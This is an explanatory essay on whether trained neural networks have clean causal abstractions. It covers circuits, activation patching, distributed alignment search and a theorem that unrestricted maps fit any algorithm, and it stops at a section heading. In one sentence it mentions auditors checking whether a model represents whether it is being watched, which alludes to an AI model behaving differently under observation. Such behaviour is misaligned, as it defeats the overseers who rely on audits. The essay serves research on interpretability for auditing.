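# Why expect trained neural networks to have clean causal abstractions?

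## What interpretability researchers assume about trained networks

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer program adjusts those numbers until the function performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network performs its task. Researchers look for a causal account, which consists of a small set of variables inside the network and rules for how those variables affect each other and the output.

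Researchers who look for a short, accurate account of how a trained network works assume that one exists. This isn't obvious, because a network can work well whether or not there is such an account, and nobody writes one down beforehand.

### How a network gets its workings

A network's units sit in layers. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. If the vector h holds one layer's activations, the next layer's activations are

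h′ = σ(Wh + b),

where W holds the weights, b the constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same after training. Most language models are transformers, a design with a further kind of component, the attention head, which copies information from one position in a text to another.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, calculus gives the effect on L of a tiny change in each weight w, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

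w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. Gradient descent is this step, repeated a great many times. Nothing in the rule favours tidy internal variables, except insofar as they happen to lower the loss. In the words of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that parts of the network take on specialised roles which its programmers do not usually anticipate.

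### Features, circuits and patching

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying single units of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a wheel. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars because its incoming weights cause window features to excite it at the top of the image patch it covers and wheel features to excite it at the bottom.

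Olah and colleagues drew three claims from cases like this and labelled them speculative. The first is that features are the basic components of networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer. The second is that weights join features into circuits that people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they had only anecdotal evidence for this. They also found units that fit this picture badly, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explained such units by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

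The car detector is a fragment of a much larger computation. Probably the best example of a circuit that can be written out in full is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, and the circuit for this works in two steps. Early in the network, one unit activates on any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it shifts the prediction towards the matching mark.

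The circuit has twelve nodes and nine connections. When Gao and colleagues froze everything else in the network at its average activation, the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. This is about as good as results in the field get, but the designers trained this network to be easy to read. In ordinary dense networks with the same overall prediction loss, the smallest circuits for the same set of tasks were roughly sixteen times larger.

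Freezing part of the network is a blunt test because activations carry many kinds of information at once. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activations carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows where that information is. The choice of prompts determines which information the experiment locates. If the saved activations had come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment would have located the language of the text instead.

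It is easy to conclude too much from patching results. Suppose unit C becomes active only when A and B are both active. An experimenter who tries to restore a missing behaviour by repairing A alone will see no effect, since B is still wrong, and may conclude that A is irrelevant. Breaking A in a working run would have revealed its role. If C instead needs only one of the two, repairing A restores the behaviour, but breaking A does nothing because B is enough. Real networks contain arrangements of this second kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when an experimenter disables another head and, in one study, compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the copied activation may not be compatible with its new context, and that the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread across many units.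 Even careful patching gives direct evidence only about the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

### The known levels and the unknown one

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from cognitive science. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. Marr's example was a cash register. Its goal is addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the bill. Its algorithm might use decimal or binary digits, and its implementation might use gears or transistors.

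People wrote the neural network's training objective, so the top level has a clear starting point. The bottom level is completely open to inspection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers have every weight to arbitrary precision, can repeat any run exactly and can intervene anywhere. It compares this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body. The middle level still has to be filled in. Researchers could always list every multiplication and addition between input and output, but that list, though true and complete, would be as long as the computation itself and would not help anyone understand the network. They want a much shorter description that is still accurate about how the network produces its output. Knowing the training objective and the arithmetic does not guarantee that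 such a description exists.

The usual reason for optimism is an analogy with software. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the binary file that a processor runs. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. Engineers can work out what an unfamiliar binary does, even though no one could try every possible input, because the code is a finite description of the program's behaviour on all of them, just as a network's weights are a finite description of the network's behaviour.

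The analogy with compiled programs breaks down because a trained network never had source code. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) notes that programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, whereas training goes directly from an objective to weights. He sees the field's aim as producing the missing source code. But researchers who take apart a network can't rely on what people who take apart a binary usually know, that a readable version once existed, with variables and functions a person chose, and that the compiler preserved much of their structure.

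Because no one designed the inner workings of a trained network, there is no guarantee that they have a readable structure, but researchers may still find one. Biologists have explained a great deal about the cell, which no one designed either. Some pressures towards order may also exist without a designer. Programs store memory in bytes partly because hardware handles bytes efficiently, and Olah suggests that the nonlinear function in a network similarly encourages features to line up with single units. That would be a reason to expect some readable structure, though a much weaker one than knowing that the network was compiled from source code.

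### Three separate claims

Researchers' assumptions are hard to pin down, partly because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. A promising candidate is the causal abstraction, a smaller causal model whose variables map onto the network's states so that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Such an abstraction is clean if it is faithful to the network, much shorter than it, made of parts that interact little, and valid over a stated range of inputs. Even under this definition, "networks have clean causal abstractions" can mean that a clean abstraction exists (existence), that there is only one good abstraction (uniqueness), or that people can understand it (intelligibility). Uniqueness can fail when existence holds, and intelligibility can fail when both hold.

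A trained network can lack a clean causal abstraction altogether. For example, a network could return the telephone number for each of a million names, where the numbers are random and the network is only just large enough to store them. Its task would be clear and its answers perfect, but any faithful account of it would have to contain the whole directory in some form, so no account could be much shorter than the network.

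A network could take two numbers, x and y, and output x² − y², with a middle layer of two units whose activations are x and y. One account of this network uses the variables x and y and the rule "square both and subtract". Another uses the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, with the rule "multiply them", which is equivalent because x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). For x = 5 and y = 3, s is 8 and d is 2, and both accounts give 16. If an experimenter changes the activations so that s rises to 10 and d stays at 2, then x is 6 and y is 4, and both accounts correctly predict 20. No experiment on that layer can distinguish the two accounts, and neither is noticeably simpler. So a causal abstraction exists, but it isn't unique unless evidence from elsewhere in the network favors one account.

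In the third case, a unique abstraction exists but people cannot understand it. Suppose a network forecasts storms using twelve variables. These variables predict the effect of every intervention, and no other set does nearly as well. But each tracks a property of the atmosphere that meteorologists have no word for and still cannot understand after years of trying.

Researchers disagree about the second claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that interpretability should try to extract it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a single true way to divide a network into parts. They argue that in the life sciences, mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms, and the right level of description depends on what the researcher wants to do. The two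 positions conflict less than they seem to, because accounts at different levels, such as one of a nerve cell and one of the ion channels inside it, can both be true. But the two accounts of x² − y² are rivals at the same level, so nesting doesn't reconcile them. A higher-level description can sometimes reconcile conflicting accounts. Earlier studies of networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, reached conflicting conclusions about the circuits involved, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more abstract solution that the differing circuits share.

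There is less evidence that people can understand the concepts networks use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to a network's computation but no amount of explanation could make it comprehensible to people. They think the field depends on such concepts being few or unimportant. They conjecture that this is the case, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but acknowledge that they offer no arguments for it. An unfamiliar concept need not be alien. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smoothness on the other. The units puzzled them until they saw that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. But this is one simple visual feature, so it is weak evidence about the concepts inside a system that outperforms people at mathematics.

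### What depends on the answer

The practical interest is mostly in untested inputs. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Once researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, they could easily explain and predict the error.

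Gao and colleagues made a prediction of this sort from a circuit. One of their models determines whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text grows, so they predicted that very long lists would cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

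If a behaviour has no short account, developers can't use one to make such predictions and are left with testing. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

When uniqueness fails, two abstractions can predict the same output but disagree about what the network represents. Both accounts of the x² − y² network predict its output correctly, but only one includes a variable for the sum of the inputs. Safety auditors ask whether a model contains a particular variable, such as one for whether someone is watching it, and an answer that changes with the choice of abstraction is a poor basis for approving the model. If only intelligibility fails, another computer program could still use the abstraction to forecast the model's behaviour, but the auditors would have to rely on its forecasts.

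## What a causal abstraction is, and what makes one clean

A causal abstraction relates two causal models, one detailed and one small. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose rules are weighted sums and nonlinear functions. A short algorithm is also a causal model, so we can ask precisely whether a particular network implements it.

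Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to test relational reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match in the same way. The answer is yes if both pairs contain identical objects, or if both contain different ones. The answer is no if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm for this has four inputs, A1 to A4, and three rules:

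B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If an experimenter sets B1 to 0, C becomes 1, even though the first two inputs still match. Interventions matter because a variable can track something without having any effect. A unit's activation might show, on every input, whether the first pair matches, while nothing later in the network depends on it. Observation alone could not distinguish this unit from one the network uses.

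### Matching states and matching interventions

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, we need two translations. The alignment map τ (tau) turns a state of the network, meaning all its activations on one run, into values for the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω (omega), turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in some allowed set,

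τ(run(L with i)) = run(H with ω(i)).

The left side alters the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the altered algorithm. Both sides must give the same state. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). The definition also requires ω to preserve the order of interventions, so that if one intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation.

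This definition proved too permissive. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a case in which the small model lacks a causal link it should have and still counts as an exact transformation. The equation also has to hold only for the allowed interventions, so a short list of them leaves the two models only loosely related. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) by having τ determine ω, so nobody can separately pick a convenient translation of the interventions. They call an abstraction strong if it covers every possible intervention on the small model, but add that this is sometimes too much to ask and that a weaker abstraction can still be useful.

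They also defined constructive abstraction, the version that interpretability researchers mostly start from. It divides the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftover variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Each of the other groups has its own map from its activations to the value of the matching variable, and together these maps make up τ. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to the kinds of intervention that researchers perform on neural networks.

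### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a network that solves hierarchical equality. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

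At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum is the size of the gap between x1 and x2. Likewise, h3 + h4 is the gap between x3 and x4. The second layer computes

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4),

and the output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4).

If p is the first gap and q the second, this simplifies to y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). Suppose every input is 0 or 1. If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is y. If neither matches, p and q are both 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, and y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An output of zero therefore means yes, and a positive output means no.

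In the alignment, B1 corresponds to h1 and h2 together and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 when y is zero or less, and no variable corresponds to the second layer. To test B1, an experimenter can use activation patching, which the literature on causal abstraction calls an interchange intervention. In this example, the experimenter runs the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), but sets h1 and h2 to the values they have on a source input, (1, 0, 1, 1).

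| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network answers no on both the base and the source, but yes after the swap. The algorithm also answers yes when B1 changes from 1 to 0. Neither original run produced a yes, so the swap can't have worked by copying a finished answer from one run to the other.

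The sixteen binary inputs give 256 choices of base and source for this test. The test succeeds for all of them because the rest of the network depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. The same holds for B2. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of the network on binary inputs.

Some interventions produce states that the alignment map has to leave undefined. Suppose the experimenter sets h1 and h2 to 0.5 each, which no binary input does. The rule for B1 translates this as a match because the two values are equal, but they sum to 1, so the rest of the network behaves as if the pair differed. Interchange interventions on a single group of units avoid this problem because they only use values that some real input produces.

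Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. In this network, the first operation drops the second layer. The next merges h1 and h2 into one variable with three possible values, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into a single value, "different". This discards which of the two inputs was larger, which the abstraction can do because nothing later in the network uses that information.

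### Changing the variables

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and a variable of the algorithm may not have units to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two units that computes whether both of its inputs are 1. To two decimal places, its units are

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

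and it answers yes when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. One might guess that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. On the base input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source (1, 1), h1 is 0.60. Putting that value into the base run should make the answer yes if h1 stands for the first input. But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays no.

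The two units together contain all the information about x1 and x2, but each unit mixes the two inputs because the weights rotate the plane of possible inputs by 20 degrees. An experimenter who rotates the activations back by 20 degrees gets two new coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the experimenter's rotation sets both units, to 0.60 and 1.28. The total is then 0.08 and the answer is yes, as the algorithm predicts. The failed test was therefore evidence against the choice of variables, not against the algorithm.

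A rotation like this is a one-to-one change of variables, so it loses no information about the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard's main definition, abstraction-under-translation, allows any one-to-one change of the network's variables, followed by a constructive abstraction of the result. On their view, a network can implement an algorithm only if the algorithm abstracts the network in this way.

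Rotated coordinates, however, are always at right angles, so a layer can have only as many of them as it has units. In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than that. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, consider three concepts that lie along three directions in a two-dimensional layer. An experimenter cannot set all three independently, because any two of them already fix the layer's state.

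### Finding the rotation in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on hierarchical equality, representing each object as a random vector. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. But we can't tell by looking at its weights whether it computes B1 and B2 as intermediate steps. To find out, the researchers developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a suitable rotation of a layer.

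The experimenter first picks a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. Each training example for the search consists of a base input and one or more source inputs. The program runs the network on all of them and rotates the layer's activations with the current rotation R. It then replaces the base's coordinates for B1 with those from one source, and the coordinates for B2 with those from another. It rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation. With two sources, the new activations are

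h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source1 + P₂Rh_source2),

where P₁ keeps only the coordinates for B1, P₂ keeps those for B2, and P₀ keeps the rest. The remaining coordinates hold everything the algorithm says nothing about. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace that should make no difference to the behaviour.

The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm to get the answer the network should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to that answer. The network's weights stay frozen, so the search can't train the network to implement the algorithm. It only changes how the experimenter reads and edits the layer. In this original version, the experimenter must find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version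 that learns this number too.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task, so it measures the quality of the alignment only when the inputs differ. In a task with two equally common answers, a useless alignment scores about 0.50.

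For the algorithm with both B1 and B2, the best rotation of the first layer scored 1.00, while a brute-force search through groups of units reached at most 0.60. The best rotation scored only 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third. This fits a network that computes the two comparisons early and then combines them.

The figure of 0.60 slightly understates how well an alignment with units can score, because the brute-force search covered only groups of neighbouring units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the alignment with single units closest to their learned rotation. It scored 0.73, so the search had missed some better groupings, but this is still far below 1.00. The rotation scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs on the same data that the search used.

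The comparison with other algorithms is more convincing. One alternative has a single intermediate variable for the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. It solves the task just as well, but no rotation of any layer scored above 0.55 for it, so the method can distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers. However, the search itself can also raise scores. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to untrained networks with random weights, it failed on small ones, but scores rose once the layer was far wider than the input.

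A perfect score can also mislead about what a variable represents. The same group trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". They found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split the implication variable's coordinates into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with a score of up to 0.98. The network was storing the words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. In the equality network, the equivalent test scored about 0.50, which suggests that this network does store the result of the comparison.

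### Approximate abstraction and precision

Networks that perform complicated tasks will probably never match a short algorithm exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how badly the equation for τ and ω fails. It requires a measure of distance between two states of the algorithm, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the distances as one number. IIA is the special case in which only the output is compared, each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and the scores are averaged.

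IIA is an average, so it can be high even when an abstraction fails in rare cases. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead used the largest error in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). By that standard, an abstraction with an IIA of 0.99 is still as bad as its worst prediction. The worst case matters more to an auditor who wants to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour, but it is much harder to establish by experiment because nobody can run every intervention on a large network.

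Someone also has to decide how much error is acceptable. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* (2025) that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision," and he describes two absurd extremes. One is a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three. The table accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large language model, but it predicts text worse than GPT-1, an early and very small language model, and nobody would say that it explains the large one. At the other extreme, someone could try to explain every digit of every weight. Much of that detail is accidental and comes from noise in the data, the particular sample of examples, random choices during training, and the network's limited ability to represent many of the functions it learns, which it can only approximate.

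Vaintrob points out that the obvious compromise, explaining everything that lowers the loss, would require explaining every example the network has memorised. Counting only what helps on new data would still include some memorisation. An obscure quotation that appears a few dozen times on the internet will probably be in both the training and test data, so a circuit that memorised it would count as general. There is a spectrum between memorising one example and learning a general rule.

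Vaintrob suggests degrading the network, for instance by using a version from earlier in its training, and checking whether the proposed explanation still holds. If it holds in a much weaker version, it describes something that doesn't depend on the network's finer details. This seems a sensible way to report precision, although he concedes that it can take a lot of resources and that the right scale will vary with the question. It also means that the claim "this network has a causal abstraction" is incomplete until someone says how much error they allow.

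### What makes an abstraction clean

An abstraction can meet any of these definitions without being useful. For example, every network is an exact abstraction of itself under the identity map. A clean abstraction must meet several further criteria, which can conflict with each other.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Interchange interventions test more than behaviour, but IIA is still calculated from the network's output. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter kind of abstraction in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own piece of the network. They note that there is no consensus on which notion suits which situation.

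Making an explanation more faithful often makes it longer. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, accepts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because a computer program would use it. Such an explanation might be extremely valuable, but it would not be a clean abstraction. A short explanation can also fail to be one. The shortest account of the equality network, "it answers yes when the pairs match in the same way", describes the task but leaves out the mechanism.

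The parts of a clean abstraction should also interact little, so that people can study them one at a time. Lee Sharkey, who works on methods for splitting a network's weights into components, describes related requirements in an interview, AXRP's *41* (2025). He wants the components to be simple, to add up to the original network, and to be needed in as small a number as possible for any one input. Weak interaction can conflict with brevity even in a network that computes x² − y². If the variables are x and y, the effect of changing x does not depend on y. If they are s = x + y and d = x − y, the rule is shorter, just s × d, but the effect of changing s is proportional to d.

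An abstraction should also specify the range of inputs on which it holds. The hand-built equality network is exact for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for all numbers. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the correct output is yes. The gaps are 200 and 1, and the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no. In general, the network outputs no exactly when one gap is more than 199 times the other. An account that uses this rule, with the two gaps as its variables, is faithful for every input. The account with B1 and B2 is easier to understand, and each of its variables needs only two values, but it holds on a narrower range. Which account is cleaner depends on the inputs the network will receive.

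Finally, the alignment map should be simple. Otherwise the map can perform computation that we then attribute to the network. But requiring a simpler map can lower IIA. In the equality experiments, matching variables to groups of units gave an IIA of at most 0.73, and only a rotation, which is a more complicated map, reached 1.00. Many researchers use only linear maps such as rotations because they expect networks to store features along directions, but the general definition allows any one-to-one change of variables, including non-linear ones.

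Geiger, Harding and Icard use another small circuit to show what this permits. One of its variables, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but D1 equals D2 exactly when it does. An experimenter can therefore define B2 as "D1 equals D2", and the circuit then counts as an implementation of the original algorithm. But setting B1 to 1 now takes a strange intervention, in which the experimenter sets D1 to 1 and also replaces the rule for D2 with one that looks only at the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even this as an implementation when the aim is to explain and control one fixed behaviour. For predicting what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs, they think the map needs tighter limits.

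## Why the mere existence of an abstraction proves little

Whether a network counts as running an algorithm depends on which alignment maps we accept. Philosophers raised this problem long before it was applied to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple model of a computer that moves between a fixed set of internal states. If he was right, saying that a brain runs a particular algorithm is true but uninformative, because a rock runs it too.

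The argument relies on our freedom to choose which physical states count as which computational states. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, while an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. We could do the same for any other sequence of four states. John Searle drew a broader conclusion in 1992, which *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) summarises as the view that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. On this view, an object computes something only relative to an observer who interprets it that way.

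The usual reply is that matching one history isn't enough. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) explains that the philosopher David Chalmers also requires a system to respond correctly under alternative inputs. The rock's translation covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the automaton had received a different input. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Putnam's argument extends to these hypothetical cases if we can still define physical states however we like. Chalmers's full account also requires each of a computational state's several components to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts to affect each other in the way the components do.

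Constructive abstraction meets this demand almost exactly, because it assigns a separate group of units to each variable. This limits what can count as a part, as long as the groups consist of actual units. But if an experimenter may first apply any one-to-one change of variables, the parts can again be almost anything.

### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much this freedom allows. Their Theorem 1 covers any neural network and any algorithm for the same task. Under five assumptions, each layer has a one-to-one change of variables that makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network. "Perfect" here means that the algorithm predicts the result of every interchange intervention, including those that take their values from a run with earlier interventions. The assumptions are:

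- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
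- The network solves the task.

Large language models probably come close to meeting these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

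The second assumption does exclude some networks, such as the hand-built equality network. When its inputs are 0 or 1, first pairs of (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h1 = h2 = 0. Nothing after that point can recover which object the pair contained, so no map, however complicated, can find a variable for the first object's identity in that layer.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first deals with states that the layer reaches before anyone intervenes on it. One could list these states, but not all the real values a coordinate can take, so the map can give each state a different number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the input. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair of objects matches. The translation rule for this variable reads its coordinate, recovers the input and compares the two objects itself, even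 if the network never compared them.

The second stage deals with swapping one coordinate, which usually gives a combination that no real input produces. The experimenter has to turn this combination back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. The proof uses activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Each combination can have its own, because a small enough change to the activations leaves a clear answer unchanged, so there are many to choose from.

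The map now contains both the algorithm and a table of the network's responses. The abstraction looks short only because we haven't counted the map's length. If we count it, the theorem's abstractions are far from clean. The theorem doesn't settle whether a network has a clean abstraction, but it shows that perfect IIA is no evidence of one when we place no limits on the map.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

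A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They compared three kinds of map. One matched variables to groups of units, one was linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search, and one was a reversible neural network, which computes a non-linear function with an exact inverse. They could make the reversible network more powerful by adding layers or widening it. They measured IIA on interventions not used to train the maps.

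The first experiment used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer, trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, IIA for the two comparisons fell sharply by the third layer, which is the familiar pattern. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The linear result therefore shows where the network makes its comparisons only if we have a reason to prefer linear maps.

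The same thing happened in a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then answers yes if both checks succeed. Another checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. Linear maps fitted the first algorithm better, especially in later layers, but large non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly.

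Non-linear maps did not fit every algorithm. For the one that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at chance, about 50 percent. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99 percent on its training data. With 1,280,000, it never passed 55 percent, even on the training data. The theorem's map probably exists for this network, but it was too complicated for the reversible network to learn.

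Distances between activations suggest why. In the inputs, the closest two examples that disagreed on at least one comparison were about twice as far apart as the closest two that agreed on both. By the third layer, this ratio was roughly 45. Training had brought examples that differ only in ways the task ignores closer together. The identity of the first object was still there in principle, but it had become very hard to extract. This is evidence of real structure that IIA with an unlimited map would not detect.

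The results on untrained networks are more worrying. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can't do the task. Yet with the most powerful maps, the algorithm with both comparisons reached an IIA of over 80 percent on untrained networks for the equality task.

Sutter and colleagues got an even starker result with Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In the indirect object task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then begins a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then names the other person.

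Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, though less accurately once those models were fully trained. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 percent at all four sizes when the models had random weights.

Each test run passes through the map and back, so the map can rewrite the activations into ones that happen to produce the right name, even if the model could never produce that name without the map. The experimenter may therefore be measuring the map's ability rather than the model's.

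### What changes during training

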